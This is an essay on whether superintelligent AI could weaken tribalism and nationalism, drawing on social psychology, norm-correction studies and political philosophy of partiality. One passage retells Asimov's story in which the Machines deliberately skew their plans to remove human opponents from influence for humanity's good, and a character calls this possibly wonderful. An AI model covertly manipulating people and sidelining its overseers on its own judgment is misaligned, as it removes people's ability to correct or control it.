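# Could a superintelligence help humanity overcome tribalism, nationalism and other collective illusions?

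## The hope and where it comes from

Some writers hope that an artificial intelligence far more capable than any person could weaken the group loyalties that set nations, faiths and political parties against one another. Many of these conflicts continue even though both sides would gain from ending them. This hope goes back at least to a Catholic theologian of the 1920s and a science fiction story of 1950, and Robert Wright's book *The God Test*, published in June 2026, has revived discussion of it.

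A superintelligence is an AI that greatly exceeds the best human minds in almost every kind of thinking, including persuasion, planning and science. A chess program does not qualify because it outperforms people at only one game. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so every experiment on AI and group hostility has used a weaker system, such as a present-day chatbot, and any claim about what a superintelligence would do is an inference. Scaling up the results is risky because a system that argues better than people do could calm or inflame a quarrel faster than they can.

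Tribalism is the habit of favouring one's own group, such as a party, a religion or a football club, and judging outsiders by harsher standards. Nationalism is the view that one's nation has a special claim on one's loyalty and a right to govern itself and, in its hostile forms, also that the nation is superior to others. A Norwegian who wants Norway to run its own affairs and wishes Sweden well is a nationalist with very little tribalism, so an AI that ended tribalism would not have to end nations. A collective illusion is a false belief that many members of a group share, or that they wrongly think the others share. Group loyalty may or may not fit that description.

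### The minimal group experiments

Much of what psychologists believe about tribalism goes back to experiments that Henri Tajfel of the University of Bristol ran around 1970. Earlier work, above all Muzafer Sherif's, had traced hostility between groups to real conflicts of interest, such as competition for scarce goods. Tajfel wanted to know whether people would favour their own group without such a conflict. According to *The Minimal Group Paradigm and its maximal impact in research* (Otten, 2016), his team planned to start with a situation so bare that they expected nobody to discriminate, then add elements one at a time until somebody did. But participants favoured their own group even in the bare situation.

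Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas describe the procedure in *Minimal Group Effect*. Participants aged 14 and 15 guessed how many dots appeared on a screen, or said whether they preferred paintings by Klee or by Kandinsky. The experimenters then privately told each participant that he or she was in the overestimator or underestimator group, or in the Klee or Kandinsky group. The groups were supposedly based on the answers, but the experimenters assigned people at random. No participant knew which group anyone else was in. Each participant then divided money, none of which he or she would receive, between two anonymous people, typically one from the ingroup (the group a person counts as "us") and one from the outgroup ("them"). Participants did this by choosing among pairs of payments in a table.

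The tables were cleverly designed to set different motives against each other. In an example from Otten, one option awards 12 points to the ingroup member and 11 to the outgroup member, while another awards 11 and 9. The first option is better for the ingroup member and for the two people together (23 points against 20). The second option's only advantage is that it widens the ingroup's lead from one point to two, so anyone who picks it is giving up points for a bigger lead.

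In *Social categorization and intergroup behaviour* (1971), Tajfel, Billig and colleagues found that fairness strongly influenced many of the participants' choices. But participants also reliably favoured their own group, and sometimes gave it less than they could have so that it would get more than the other group. The experiment was designed to rule out individual self-interest and earlier hostility as explanations, so the category itself seemed to cause the favouritism.

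Tajfel and John Turner developed social identity theory from these results in 1979. According to the theory, people draw part of their self-esteem from their groups, so they want those groups to compare well with others. A larger payment does not improve the comparison if the other group's payment grows just as much. *The Destructive Effect of Ingroup Competition on Ingroup Favoritism* summarises later research in which people who identified strongly with a group favoured it more and stayed committed to it when it was threatened.

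If this is right, some people would still want to rank their own group above others even if an AI ended every shortage, because they want the ranking for its own sake. A more hopeful reading is that these loyalties may not be hard to redirect, since later experimenters found the same favouritism when they assigned people to groups openly at random, for instance by tossing a coin.

It is less certain how far the result applies outside the laboratory. Critics complained early on that Tajfel's tables did not measure the different motives independently, and researchers replicated the main finding with better tables. Other objections have been harder to answer. Participants may favour the ingroup because they expect its members to return the favour, which would mean that self-interest still plays a part. They may also extend their good opinion of themselves to a group they have just joined, without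 having any view of the other group. The bias also appears mostly when people hand out good things. In research that Otten reviews, putting people into categories had no reliable effect when they had to assign punishments or bad traits, though Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues report that studies of this asymmetry conflict. The experiments are therefore better evidence that people favour their own group than that they want to hurt another.

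*Manufacturing Pessimism*, a critique of how social psychologists came to present human nature, argues that people outside the laboratory divide things by merit, need and past dealings, and that norms restrain open partiality. Tajfel's participants had none of that information, and they probably knew they were in an experiment. This is a fair objection to reading the studies as a measure of everyday bias, but a weaker objection to the narrower claim that a trivial category can be enough to cause bias.

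The effect extends beyond British teenagers. Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup's *Cognitive processes of ingroup favoritism across 20 countries* (2025) found favouritism in every country studied, though its size varied considerably. Overall, the odds that a participant made the generous choice were about 4.6 times as high when the other person belonged to the ingroup. People who were more generous in general differentiated more between ingroup and outgroup than selfish people did, except in a few countries where the pattern reversed. Making people kinder may therefore leave them just as partial to their own group.

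Another experiment in Otten's review is relevant to any plan to improve relations by informing people. Preschool children joined a minimal group and then watched a video in which one speaker named familiar objects correctly and another named them wrongly. Children normally trust the accurate speaker when they later hear the name of an unfamiliar object. When the accurate speaker came from the outgroup and the inaccurate one from the ingroup, they did not prefer the accurate one. Accuracy might likewise not be enough to earn trust for an AI that people regard as belonging to the other side.

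### From the noosphere to the Machines

Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French palaeontologist and Catholic priest whose work the Church suppressed, gave a technological form to the hope that humanity will outgrow its divisions. Robert Wright retells the idea in *The God We Deserve*, a June 2026 interview on the Cognitive Revolution podcast. Teilhard thought that the earth had first had a sphere of rock and then a sphere of life, and that communications technology was now adding a sphere of mind, or noosphere, a word that appeared in 1923. Individual people were something like its neurons, and he called the whole a brain of brains. He also saw a moral direction in the process, because people would have to become better to get past the conflicts in its way, and he thought God willed it. The process would end in what he called the Omega Point, a final state of universal consciousness. In this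 picture, machines connect people but do not yet think for them.

In Isaac Asimov's story "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), four great Regions have replaced the old nations, and computers called the Machines plan the world's economy. Stephen Byerley, who coordinates the Regions, reflects that Europe's dynastic, religious and nationalist wars never settled the questions behind them; in each case circumstances changed and people stopped caring about the question. The Machines have now made economic rivalry irrelevant in the same way. But small errors have begun to appear in their plans, and the robot psychologist Susan Calvin works out that the errors are deliberate. The Machines are quietly easing their human opponents out of positions of influence, for humanity's good as they calculate it. Byerley finds this horrible, but Calvin thinks it may be wonderful, since it means that people can avoid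 all future conflicts. Teilhard had expected human beings to improve, whereas Asimov leaves them much as they were and changes the world around them.

Geoff Mulgan, who ran Britain's National Endowment for Science, Technology and the Arts, came closer to the language of illusion in his book *Big Mind* (2018). In an excerpt published by Nautilus as *Collective Intelligence Will End Identity-based Politics*, he imagines human brains and digital systems combining into forms of consciousness that would "dissolve the artificial illusions of self and separate identity". He is more cautious than the headline, granting that the prospect would terrify many people and that too much collective thinking could threaten originality. He also observes that science has accumulated over two thousand years but wisdom apparently has not, since nobody has improved on the Buddha or Lao Tzu. So far, more intelligence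 has not brought more of the kind of insight this hope requires.

### Wright's two claims

Wright is an American journalist who has written about evolutionary psychology, Buddhism and the growth of cooperation. He sets out the argument of *The God Test* in a conversation with a law professor on the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Rozenshtein and Wright, 2026). Some of the worst dangers of AI cross borders, such as a terrorist with an AI-designed pathogen or an automated hacking system let loose on other countries' infrastructure. No government can protect its citizens from these by national policy alone. Governments will need assurance about what others are building, and AI is harder to inspect than nuclear weapons. This requires some international governance, which in turn requires fewer and milder conflicts, especially between the United States and China. Wright thinks the obstacle is a set of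 inborn biases that he calls "the psychology of tribalism".

The bias Wright emphasizes most is attribution error, which he understands as the tendency to explain an ally's bad conduct by the pressures the ally was under, and an enemy's by the enemy's character. His examples come from American policy. The US government regards its restrictions on chip sales to China as defensive, while many Chinese people, he says, believe the purpose is to keep their country down. His remedy is cognitive empathy, which means understanding how a situation looks to someone else, without necessarily sharing their feelings or agreeing with them. Wright practices it through meditation, though he accepts that there are other ways. In *Robert Wright sees an ‘earthquake’ coming from AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026), he describes the goal as a form of enlightenment, by which he means clear perception free of built-in bias.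 Lessons in logic would not be enough. According to Bayesian Investor's *Book review*, he holds that people readily spot fallacies when they want to, but that tribal motives stop them from wanting to.

In all of this, AI is the problem, and people must become less tribal to handle it. But the publisher, Simon & Schuster, adds in its description that the machines themselves could help people "transcend the psychological impediments to human concord". Wright makes a similar claim in the Cognitive Revolution interview, where he argues that AI can help to reduce tribalism within and between countries. A chatbot could, for example, show a user that his own habits annoy his wife as much as hers annoy him. Wright would also like someone to build a "cognitive empathy machine", which would research how any dispute looks to the people of another country and what constraints their government is under.

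The two claims have opposite directions of cause. On the first, people overcome tribalism and for that reason manage AI well. On the second, AI arrives and people become less tribal because of it. Both may be true, but evidence for one is not evidence for the other, and there is a problem of timing if anyone tries to join them. Suppose nations must cooperate before anyone can safely build a superintelligence. Then a superintelligence comes too late to produce that cooperation, and the help would have to come from the weaker systems that exist beforehand. Wright's own examples are of this modest kind. They would also have to work quickly, since Shapira, in *AI Dystopia Is Just 8 Years Away*, summarises him as expecting a dystopia within about eight years on the present course. (He hopes as well that shared fear of AI will draw people together, but an AI can frighten people into cooperating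 without helping them at all.)

Reviewers have mostly taken up the first claim. *Kirkus* praised the book's case for "bending AI closer to human values by changing ourselves", as quoted in Simon & Schuster's *The God Test* (2026). The economist Tyler Cowen's summary of the opening chapter, in New Savanna's *Tyler Cowen on Robert Wright’s The God Test* (2026), lists among Wright's starting points that human thought needs a major reorientation and that few people now seem inclined to attempt one. Publishers Weekly's review, *The God Test* (2026), found the book "intriguing but unconvincing" and its remedies too simple. More specifically, Rozenshtein suggested to Wright that even the fiercest opponents of China would welcome cooperation if they could have it, so the problem may be a lack of institutions that make cooperation safe, and a change of heart would not supply those.

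The most common objection is historical. Scialabba (2026), in *AI*, agrees that people should rise above their tribal biases, but points out that the case for nuclear disarmament was just as clear sixty years ago, and the case for controlling greenhouse gases thirty years ago. The New Republic's reviewer, who shares Wright's liking for international institutions, writes that the threat of nuclear war has lasted for more than eighty years without making anyone wiser or more cooperative. That overstates the history, since the nuclear powers did sign arms control treaties, but it is a good reason to doubt that danger alone will change people. It tells us little about the second claim, which is about AI explaining to people how the other side sees things. The reviewer also rejects that claim, writing that "no tool will force us to mature", but Wright says only that AI could help. The blogger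 Bayesian Investor is more sympathetic, and thinks that AI companies have so far had good incentives to train chatbots that lower polarization, and that many users may come to trust these chatbots as a source outside the tribes.

### Four mechanisms and four questions

An AI might do what these writers hope in four ways. It could correct people's false beliefs about other groups. It could widen the group that people identify with, so that former outsiders count as "us". It could settle disputes and remove the reasons to fight, as Asimov's Machines do. Or it could change what people value by drawing them into moral reflection.

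Each of these raises three questions. The first is whether an AI could reduce group hostility at all, and this is the one on which experiments with present systems provide the most evidence. The second is whether it would, since a very able system might belong to a government that benefits from the hostility, or to a company whose customers prefer to hear that they are right. The third is whether the change would last. Someone who feels warmer toward the other party after half an hour with a chatbot goes back to the same friends and the same news, and perhaps to other chatbots that encourage the opposite feeling.

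The last question is whether it should happen, and success on the other three would make this one more pressing. In Asimov's story, Calvin and Byerley disagree about it even though both know the facts. Much depends on what the AI would take away. Few people would object to losing a false belief about their neighbours, but they might reasonably want to keep a loyalty that involves no mistake.

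## Which parts of group loyalty are illusions

Group loyalty has several parts, and only some of them can be false. For example, a woman who supports her nation's independence movement has beliefs about the people across the border, about what her compatriots think, and about where the nation came from, a story she learned at school. She also takes it for granted that the nation exists, and she cares more about its members than about foreigners. An AI that knew all the relevant facts might find mistakes in her beliefs about the neighbours, her compatriots and the past. But it would be mistaken if it told her that her nation did not exist. Philosophers disagree about whether her extra concern for compatriots can be mistaken at all.

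### Mistakes about other people

Beliefs about outsiders are the simplest case, because many are factual claims that anyone can check. In a study published in 2018, the political scientists Douglas Ahler and Gaurav Sood asked Americans to guess the make-up of the two main parties. On average, respondents thought that 32% of Democrats were lesbian, gay, bisexual or transgender, when about 6% were, and that 38% of Republicans earned more than $250,000 a year, when about 2% did.

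Beliefs about motives are harder to check and probably matter more. Wright's example of the chip restrictions depends on what American officials intend, which census data can't show. Unflattering beliefs about outsiders can also be true. Some governments do plan to invade their neighbours, and an AI committed to accuracy would have to tell those neighbours. Two sides can fight even when neither holds a false belief, for instance because neither can trust the other to keep a deal.

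People can be wrong about their own side too. In what psychologists call pluralistic ignorance, most members of a group privately hold one opinion but wrongly think that most of the others hold the opposite one. Each person keeps quiet for fear of disapproval, and everyone takes the silence for agreement. Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller documented this in 1993 by asking Princeton undergraduates how comfortable they were with drinking on campus and how comfortable the average student was. Students typically thought the average student was more comfortable than they were, which cannot be true of the student body as a whole. Over a term, the men's own attitudes shifted toward what they wrongly believed was the norm, though the women's did not. In *Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance* (1998), Schroeder and Prentice had some new students discuss the misperception and others discuss how to make responsible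 decisions about alcohol. Four to six months later, the first group reported drinking less.

A more thorough study comes from Saudi Arabia, where husbands commonly have the final say on whether their wives work. In *Misperceived Social Norms*, Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) recruited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh and surveyed them anonymously in sessions of 30, each drawn from one area. 87% of the men agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. The researchers then rewarded the men for correctly guessing how many others in their session had agreed. About three-quarters guessed too low, although the average participant knew 15 of the other 29 men.

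Next, the researchers told a random half of the men the true number. Every man then chose between an online gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching app. Of the uninformed men, 23% chose the app, and the share was 9 percentage points higher among the informed men. The information increased sign-ups only among men who had guessed too low. When the researchers phoned three to five months later, about 16% of the informed men said their wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% of the uninformed men. About 6% of the informed men reported that their wives had had an interview, compared with 1% of the uninformed men. The study was too small to show whether more of the wives had found work.

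The men might have told the researchers what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. To check this, the team ran a national online survey of about 1,500 men. In it, 82% agreed with the statement and 92% underestimated how many others did. Half of these men also answered in a way that hid their individual views. Each reported only how many statements on a list he supported, and some of the lists included the one about women working. Comparing the average counts for lists with and without that statement gave an estimate of 80% support. Misjudgment was far worse among men who rarely discussed the subject with friends and relatives, which fits the idea that silence causes it. In another experiment, a Saudi survey company told some female job-seekers about the national result. Learning it raised the share who chose a better-paid job outside the home over the same work at home from 18% to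 about 33%.

These corrections worked with little effort because most of the men already held the milder view and needed permission to act on it more than persuasion. The researchers did not ask for the men's own opinions again, so some may also have been persuaded. Group hostility can involve the same misjgment of what other people think. As Bursztyn and colleagues note, most white Americans in 1968 substantially overestimated how many other whites supported racial segregation. If people trusted an AI with their private opinions, it could find and publish gaps like this one without having to change anybody's values.

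However, it could do so only where private opinion is milder than people believe. If most members of a group do despise their neighbours, an accurate count will show the few who don't that they are outnumbered. A group that misjudges itself on one question also may not do so on another. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, a survey of students at King Saud University in Riyadh, largely reproduced the finding about support for women's work but found a markedly different pattern on questions about how that work affects the family.

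### National myths

Myths about the nation's past are also false beliefs, but people have stronger reasons to hold on to them. In *What is a Nation?* (1882), the French historian Ernest Renan argued that forgetting and even historical error are essential to creating a nation, so progress in historical research often threatens nationality. Northern and southern France came together through nearly a century of terror and extermination, he wrote, and the French had to forget those massacres, along with the killing of Protestants on St Bartholomew's Day in 1572, before they could feel like one people. They also had to forget their ancestry. By his count, no more than ten French families could offer any proof of descent from the Franks, and even that proof was defective.

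Renan's account of what holds a nation together suggests that a perfectly truthful AI would not dissolve nations just by answering questions about history. He argues that a nation rests on a shared legacy of memories together with present consent, which he calls a daily plebiscite. He also considers race, language, religion, common interests and geography, and finds that none of them makes a nation. He mocks the idea that patriotism should wait on scholarship by imagining a patriot who has shed his blood believing that he was a Celt, learns from ethnographers that he was a German, and hears ten years later that he was a Slav. If a nation rests on consent, the patriot can accept each correction and stay loyal. France has remained a nation even though historians have written openly about the massacres in its past for well over a century.

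The philosopher and anthropologist Ernest Gellner was harsher about the myths but reached a similar view of the nation. In *Nations and Nationalism* (1983), he tells the story of an invented people, the Ruritanians, peasants who speak related dialects inside the Empire of Megalomania. In their folk songs they complain of hardship but never of lacking a nation. Then other parts of the empire industrialize, and Ruritanians move to the towns for work. Most of the better-off people there speak an alien language, and the migrants soon learn the difference between dealing with someone who understands their culture and someone hostile to it. Teachers and journalists give them a national past, including a heroic bandit whom his own compatriots had captured and condemned. The nationalists sincerely believe that they are rescuing peasant culture. According to Gellner, they are replacing it with a standardized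 culture taught in schools, because an industrial society needs one.

So the Ruritanians are badly wrong about their history, but Gellner writes that the new idea of the nation "was not an illusion", because achieving some of the movement's aims relieved the troubles that had produced it. He admits that the relief would perhaps have come anyway. He also argues that the conditions of industrial life make some nationalism hard to avoid, although the particular stories are arbitrary. If he is right, an AI that refuted every legend about the bandit would not remove the grievance of a migrant who cannot deal with the town's officials in her own language.

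Some loyalties depend on false beliefs about the group. In *Is Patriotism a Virtue?*, the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre (1984) makes an influential case for patriotism, but says it is irrational in a nation that has replaced its real history with a largely fictitious one. The philosopher Simon Keller goes further and argues that patriotism inevitably brings a disposition to self-deception. As Costa (2011) explains in *The Fragility of Patriotism*, Keller thinks patriots are loyal to a country both because it is theirs and because they believe it has qualities that deserve loyalty, such as a noble history or good founding principles. This gives them a motive to ignore evidence against those qualities. If Keller is right, correcting one error would not help for long, because the motive would produce others.

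"Inevitably" seems too strong. MacIntyre discusses Adam von Trott, a German patriot whom the Nazis executed after the failed 1944 attempt on Hitler's life. Trott saw clearly enough what his country's government was, and he stayed loyal to what he thought Germany could become. Keller's point still holds for the many patriots who are less clear-sighted.

### Why "constructed" does not mean "false"

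In *Imagined Communities*, the political scientist Benedict Anderson (1983) defines a nation as "an imagined political community". He calls it imagined because the members of even the smallest nation will never meet most of the others, yet each has an image of belonging with them. He argues that cheap printing in everyday languages helped large numbers of people think of themselves in this way. Anderson is usually cited for the view that the nation itself, even without the legends, is an illusion because it exists only in people's minds, but this misreads him.

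Anderson calls nations imagined, but he considers them real. He complains that Gellner treats invention as a kind of falsity, as though there were truer communities to compare nations with. In Anderson's view, every community larger than a village where people meet face to face is imagined, and perhaps the village is too. Javanese villagers had always felt connected to people they had never seen, but they pictured the connection as a net of kinship and patronage that could stretch indefinitely. Nations are imagined differently from such networks, and they are no less genuine. Anderson may have been a little unfair to Gellner. In *Gellner on nationalism*, a debate published in Prospect, a former doctoral student credits Gellner with insisting that nations are real and powerful, though quite different from what nationalists say they are.

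Money is a helpful comparison. A twenty-euro note is a piece of printed cotton that has its value because people accept it and expect others to accept it. It is still true that the note is worth twenty euros, and anyone who calls it worthless because its value is all in the mind is wrong, since shops accept it as payment. The philosopher John Searle called facts of this sort institutional facts in *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995). They have the form "X counts as Y in context C". For example, this paper counts as money in the euro area, and this person counts as a citizen under French law. Unlike the height of a mountain, these facts depend on what people collectively accept, but a person can still be right or wrong about them.

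A man may wrongly believe that the central bank will exchange his twenty-euro note for gold. If he learns that it won't, he will probably go on spending as before, because his confidence in the note never depended on gold. The belief that the French descend from the Franks is like his belief about gold, while the belief that France exists is like his belief that the note is worth twenty euros.

Yuval Noah Harari's popular history *Sapiens* made the comparison famous in a more confusing form. Harari calls nations, money, companies and human rights fictions shared by large numbers of people. He says these fictions are not lies, since they have real force as long as people believe in them. But the word "fiction" can lead readers to conclude that an intelligent being would see through nations and discard them. Human rights are on the same list, so an AI that set out to free people from everything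 constructed would also take away one of the main protections that outsiders have.

A construct can still be bad. The racial categories of apartheid were institutional facts, and South Africans were right to abolish them. They did so by changing the law. Arguing that the categories did not exist would not have abolished them. Belgium would also cease to exist if enough people stopped thinking of themselves as Belgian and stopped running Belgian institutions. A persuasive enough AI might bring that about, but it would be abolishing a nation rather than correcting a mistake.

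### What facts can change

The remaining part of group loyalty is partiality, which means giving more moral weight to one's own family, group or country than to strangers. Partiality does not describe anything, so it cannot be false the way a guess about Republicans' incomes can.

Suppose a voter gives each compatriot a weight of 1 and each foreigner a weight of 0.2. She believes a public fund can save either 3 compatriots or 10 foreigners. Saving the compatriots is worth 3 to her and saving the foreigners is worth 10 × 0.2 = 2, so she votes to save the compatriots. Then she learns that the fund could save 20 foreigners. That option is now worth 4 to her, so she changes her vote, although her values have not changed. Any number of foreigners above 15 would have had the same effect.

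Now suppose that 10 was the right number, so there is no error about the fund to correct. She will vote for the foreigners only if her weight for them rises above 0.3, since 10 × 0.3 = 3. Anyone who wants to change her vote has to change what she values. An AI with perfect information could correct a mistake about the fund, but being well informed would not qualify it to change her values.

Real people do not give lives fixed weights, and some would refuse to add up lives at all. It may also be hard to tell whether a weight reflects someone's values or her beliefs about the facts. Suppose the voter says she counts foreigners at 0.2 because she thinks thieves take four-fifths of all foreign aid. Then she may value everyone equally, and her 0.2 is an estimate of how much aid arrives, which evidence about theft could change. An AI would have to find out whether her weight was a value or an estimate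 before it could say whether she had made a mistake, and she might not know which it was.

Some choices imply a negative weight on the outgroup's gains. In the example from Tajfel's tables, a participant could give 12 points to an ingroup member and 11 to an outgroup member, or 11 and 9. If the ingroup has a weight of 1, the second option is better only if the outgroup's weight is below −0.5. (A participant might also enjoy the wider lead, which is nearly the same preference.) A voter with such a preference would see news that the fund would save 20 foreigners instead of 10 as a further reason to vote against it. Accurate information about how much a policy benefits outsiders therefore increases support only among people who already wish outsiders some good.

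### The dispute over partiality

Whether the voter ought to raise her weight is a moral question, and one old answer is that she should raise it all the way to 1. When asked where he belonged, the ancient Cynic Diogenes replied that he was a citizen of the world. Peter Singer gave the modern argument in *The Expanding Circle* (1981). He thinks human altruism began as an evolved concern for relatives and for people who return favours. But people also reason with one another, and a person who has to justify her conduct to her group must give reasons the others could accept, not just say that it suits her. Once she admits that her interests do not count for more merely because they are hers, she can ask whether her tribe's interests do, and then whether her nation's do. Singer sees no good place to stop before the circle of concern includes every being with interests, including animals.

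The difficulty is in the move from "me" to "us". A rule that lets people favour their own compatriots is fair in one sense, because it gives a Norwegian and a Swede the same permission. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nationalism* entry describes egalitarian forms of nationalism, in which someone loyal to her own country accepts that foreigners should be loyal to theirs. To rule this out, Singer needs the further premise that a relationship is never in itself a reason to treat someone better, which his opponents deny.

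Martha Nussbaum's essay "Patriotism and Cosmopolitanism" (1994) starts from the arbitrariness of nationality. Where a person comes into the world is an accident, and she argues that it should not decide how much that person matters. She does allow people to give special attention to those around them, mainly because this is a sensible way to do good: children do better when parents look after their own than when everyone tries to look after all of them. On this argument partiality is a division of labour. Whether it is justified then depends on facts, and in particular on whether the division leaves anyone out. Parents' partiality does nothing for an orphan, and other countries' partiality does nothing for the citizens of a country too poor to protect them. (Nussbaum later became friendlier to patriotism, and defended a form of it in *Political Emotions* in 2013.)

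Samuel Scheffler, in essays collected as *Boundaries and Allegiances* (2001), defends special obligations without treating them as a means to anything else. He argues that someone who said she valued her friend, but saw no more reason to help him than to help a stranger, would not be valuing the friendship. So if people are ever right to value their relationships for their own sake, they have reasons to be partial. Scheffler also takes seriously the objection that special obligations can deepen inequality. Members of a rich and happy group already benefit from belonging to it, and if they also owe each other extra help, outsiders who were already worse off fall further behind. This matters more for nations than for friends, because the inequalities between nations are so large.

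According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, a relationship creates special obligations only if it makes people's lives better in itself, apart from any further benefits, and if those obligations are part of what the relationship is. Friendship clearly meets both conditions, but a nation is harder to judge because nearly all of its members are strangers to one another. Critics such as Paul Gomberg compare national favouritism with racism, which also means preferring strangers who share a label. In *The justification of national partiality* (1997), Hurka argues that partiality toward a nation partly has the basis that partiality toward a spouse or child seems to have, because citizens can share a history of achieving good things together, such as a public health service. This would distinguish compatriots from people who merely have the same skin colour, but it also suggests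 that loyalty should be weaker where citizens have achieved little together or their history is shameful.

David Miller, the best-known philosophical defender of nationality, agrees that the tie has value in itself, and adds a practical argument. Citizens who cooperate only for mutual advantage expect to get back what they put in. When they also think of themselves as one nation, they are more willing to let the better-off pay for those in need. In *Nation and nationalism* (2017), he objects to philosophers who dismiss nationalism as "tribal instincts and brute emotions", because they lump together nationalists who would impose their culture by force and those who want to protect a common culture while respecting individual rights. A cosmopolitan can accept much of the practical argument but reply that shared identity is useful only until people learn to be generous without it.

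MacIntyre argues, more radically, that people cannot be moral at all without particular loyalties. His argument has three premises. People learn moral rules only in the version that a particular community lives by. The goods that justify those rules are goods of that community's shared life. And people need others to hold them to moral standards. If all three are true, loyalty to the community is a precondition of morality, and it makes no sense to weigh one against the other. MacIntyre acknowledges that he has not shown the premises to be true. Liberals have a good reply to the first, which he states himself: a child also learns mathematics from particular people in a particular place, and this has no bearing on what is true in mathematics.

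MacIntyre also concedes that the patriot must put one thing beyond criticism, the nation understood as a project that links its past to its future, and may therefore support an enterprise that is bad for humanity. His example is again Trott, who had to appear to serve the Nazi cause in order to work against Hitler from inside Germany, and so strengthened it. MacIntyre calls patriotism "a permanent source of moral danger" and says that this charge cannot be rebutted. But he thinks impartial morality is dangerous too, because it allows criticism to dissolve any social tie. An army, for example, needs soldiers who will risk their lives without first deciding for themselves whether their country is in the right. This example will be less convincing to readers who think soldiers should ask that question more often.

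Most later writers take positions in between. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on patriotism, MacIntyre's lecture led several philosophers to defend limited versions of patriotism and others to reject it altogether. In Sardoč and Keller's interview *The trouble with patriotism*, Keller says the biggest disagreement is about whether a patriot can accept the basic moral equality of all human beings. Appiah, in *The Ethics of Identity* (2005), distinguishes the moral demands people face simply as persons from the ethical demands that come with thick relationships, and a person can recognize both. *When Should The Patriot Abandon Their Country?* (2025) argues that even people with good reasons to stay loyal to their country usually do more than duty requires if they stay.

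None of these arguments establishes exactly how much more compatriots should count. A moderate defender of partiality would tell the voter that she may give compatriots more weight but must not seriously harm foreigners to benefit them. The defender could not tell her whether a weight of 0.2 for foreigners is too low, though most defenders would probably find it hard to justify letting ten foreigners die to save three compatriots.

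### Whether debunking proves too much

Partiality might still turn out to be an illusion if a debunking argument succeeds. Such an argument is meant to discredit a belief by explaining where it came from. For group loyalty, the argument is roughly that people feel their own group matters more because ancestors who felt this way left more descendants, and would have done so whether or not the feeling was correct. If so, the feeling is no evidence that their group really does matter more.

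Joshua Greene, a psychologist and philosopher, supplied much of the science behind arguments of this kind. Most people approve of diverting a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. Most disapprove of pushing a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley, though this also kills one to save five. In 2001, Greene and his colleagues published a brain-scanning study in which close-up cases like the footbridge produced more activity in regions associated with emotion. Greene came to see the aversion to pushing as an automatic reaction that evolved to restrain violence at close quarters. Singer argued in "Ethics and Intuitions" (2005) that people should not trust such reactions merely because they are strong. In *Moral Tribes* (2013), Greene argues that automatic moral reactions help keep the peace within a group but work badly between groups whose reactions differ. He thinks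 people would do better to reason about consequences in those cases.

The argument is convincing against some kinds of loyalty. If experimenters can produce a feeling of loyalty by assigning people to groups with a coin toss, that feeling is not a response to shared history, mutual help or anything else that could justify it. Somebody who learns that her coolness toward foreigners works in this way has reason to distrust it, whatever her moral theory. But a long friendship, or a citizen's considered attachment to a country whose institutions she has helped to build, does not arise in this way. Scheffler's argument starts from what it means to value such a relationship, so explaining the coin-toss reflex does not undermine it. Evolution also cannot fully explain national loyalty, because Anderson dates nationalism to the end of the eighteenth century, which is far too recent for evolution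 to have selected for it. At most, evolution can have produced a readiness for group feeling that nations later used.

A bigger problem is that the argument may also discredit impartiality. Impartial morality requires counting everyone's suffering equally, which assumes that suffering is bad, and few beliefs have a more obvious evolutionary explanation. Sharon Street made an argument in 2006 that applies to cosmopolitan and patriotic values alike. She argued that evolution has influenced human values so thoroughly that, if there are moral truths independent of what anyone thinks, it would be a remarkable coincidence for people to have found them.

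Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Singer answered in 2012 that equal concern for everyone is a special case. Natural selection would hardly favour people who cared as much for distant strangers as for their own children, so they argued that the principle's appeal must come from reason. Guy Kahane replied in 2014 that this does not solve their problem. If an evolutionary origin is enough to discredit partiality, it also discredits the belief that suffering is bad, and without that belief equal concern has no content. If the belief about suffering can be defended in some other way, a defender of partiality can try the same defence. Cultural origins raise a similar difficulty. MacIntyre points out that the impersonal view of morality appeared in the West at a particular time, as the moral counterpart of liberal politics, so anyone who distrusts loyalty because of its history should examine the history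 of the impersonal view too.

Kahane's objection seems right, at least against the general form of the argument. To debunk partiality without also debunking impartiality, Singer needs an independent reason to think that impartial judgments are more reliable, and that reason would largely support his conclusion without the evolutionary argument. Perhaps such a reason exists, and perhaps people would agree on it after enough reflection. For now, an AI could tell the voter as a matter of fact that she was wrong about how many foreigners the fund could save, but if it told her that 0.2 was an illusion, it would be taking a side in an unsettled argument.

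## Correcting false beliefs about other groups

An AI that may correct the voter's mistake about the fund may also correct her mistakes about people, which probably do more to keep groups hostile. Suppose a Democrat believes that Republicans care nothing for the environment. An AI answers her particular reasons for thinking so, and she comes away with a more accurate picture. The hope is that Republicans will then seem more like her, so she will feel warmer toward them and be more willing to talk to them or work with them.

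This can fail at any step. She may refuse to have the conversation, or not believe what the AI tells her. She may accept the correction and still dislike Republicans as much as before. Or she may like them better, but only until she watches the evening news. Experiments with current chatbots support the early steps better than the later ones, and there is very little evidence of lasting change.

### Contact theory

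An older proposal is that people lose their prejudices by meeting each other. The psychologist Gordon Allport argued in *The Nature of Prejudice* (1954) that contact reduces prejudice when members of two groups meet as equals, share a goal, cooperate to reach it, and have the support of law, custom or the authorities. In 2006, Thomas Pettigrew and Linda Tropp pooled 515 studies and found that contact typically reduces prejudice, and that Allport's conditions helped but were not essential. They also found that contact works because people learn about the outgroup, become less anxious about dealing with its members, and come to empathize with them. Learning mattered less than the other two, which is discouraging for an AI whose main strength is providing information.

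Many of the studies they pooled did not assign people to contact at random, and tolerant people may seek out more contact. Paluck, Green and Green (2019), in *The contact hypothesis re-evaluated*, therefore included only experiments that assigned contact at random and measured prejudice after a delay, and found just 27. Contact still typically reduced prejudice, but the effects were substantially weaker for ethnic or racial prejudice.

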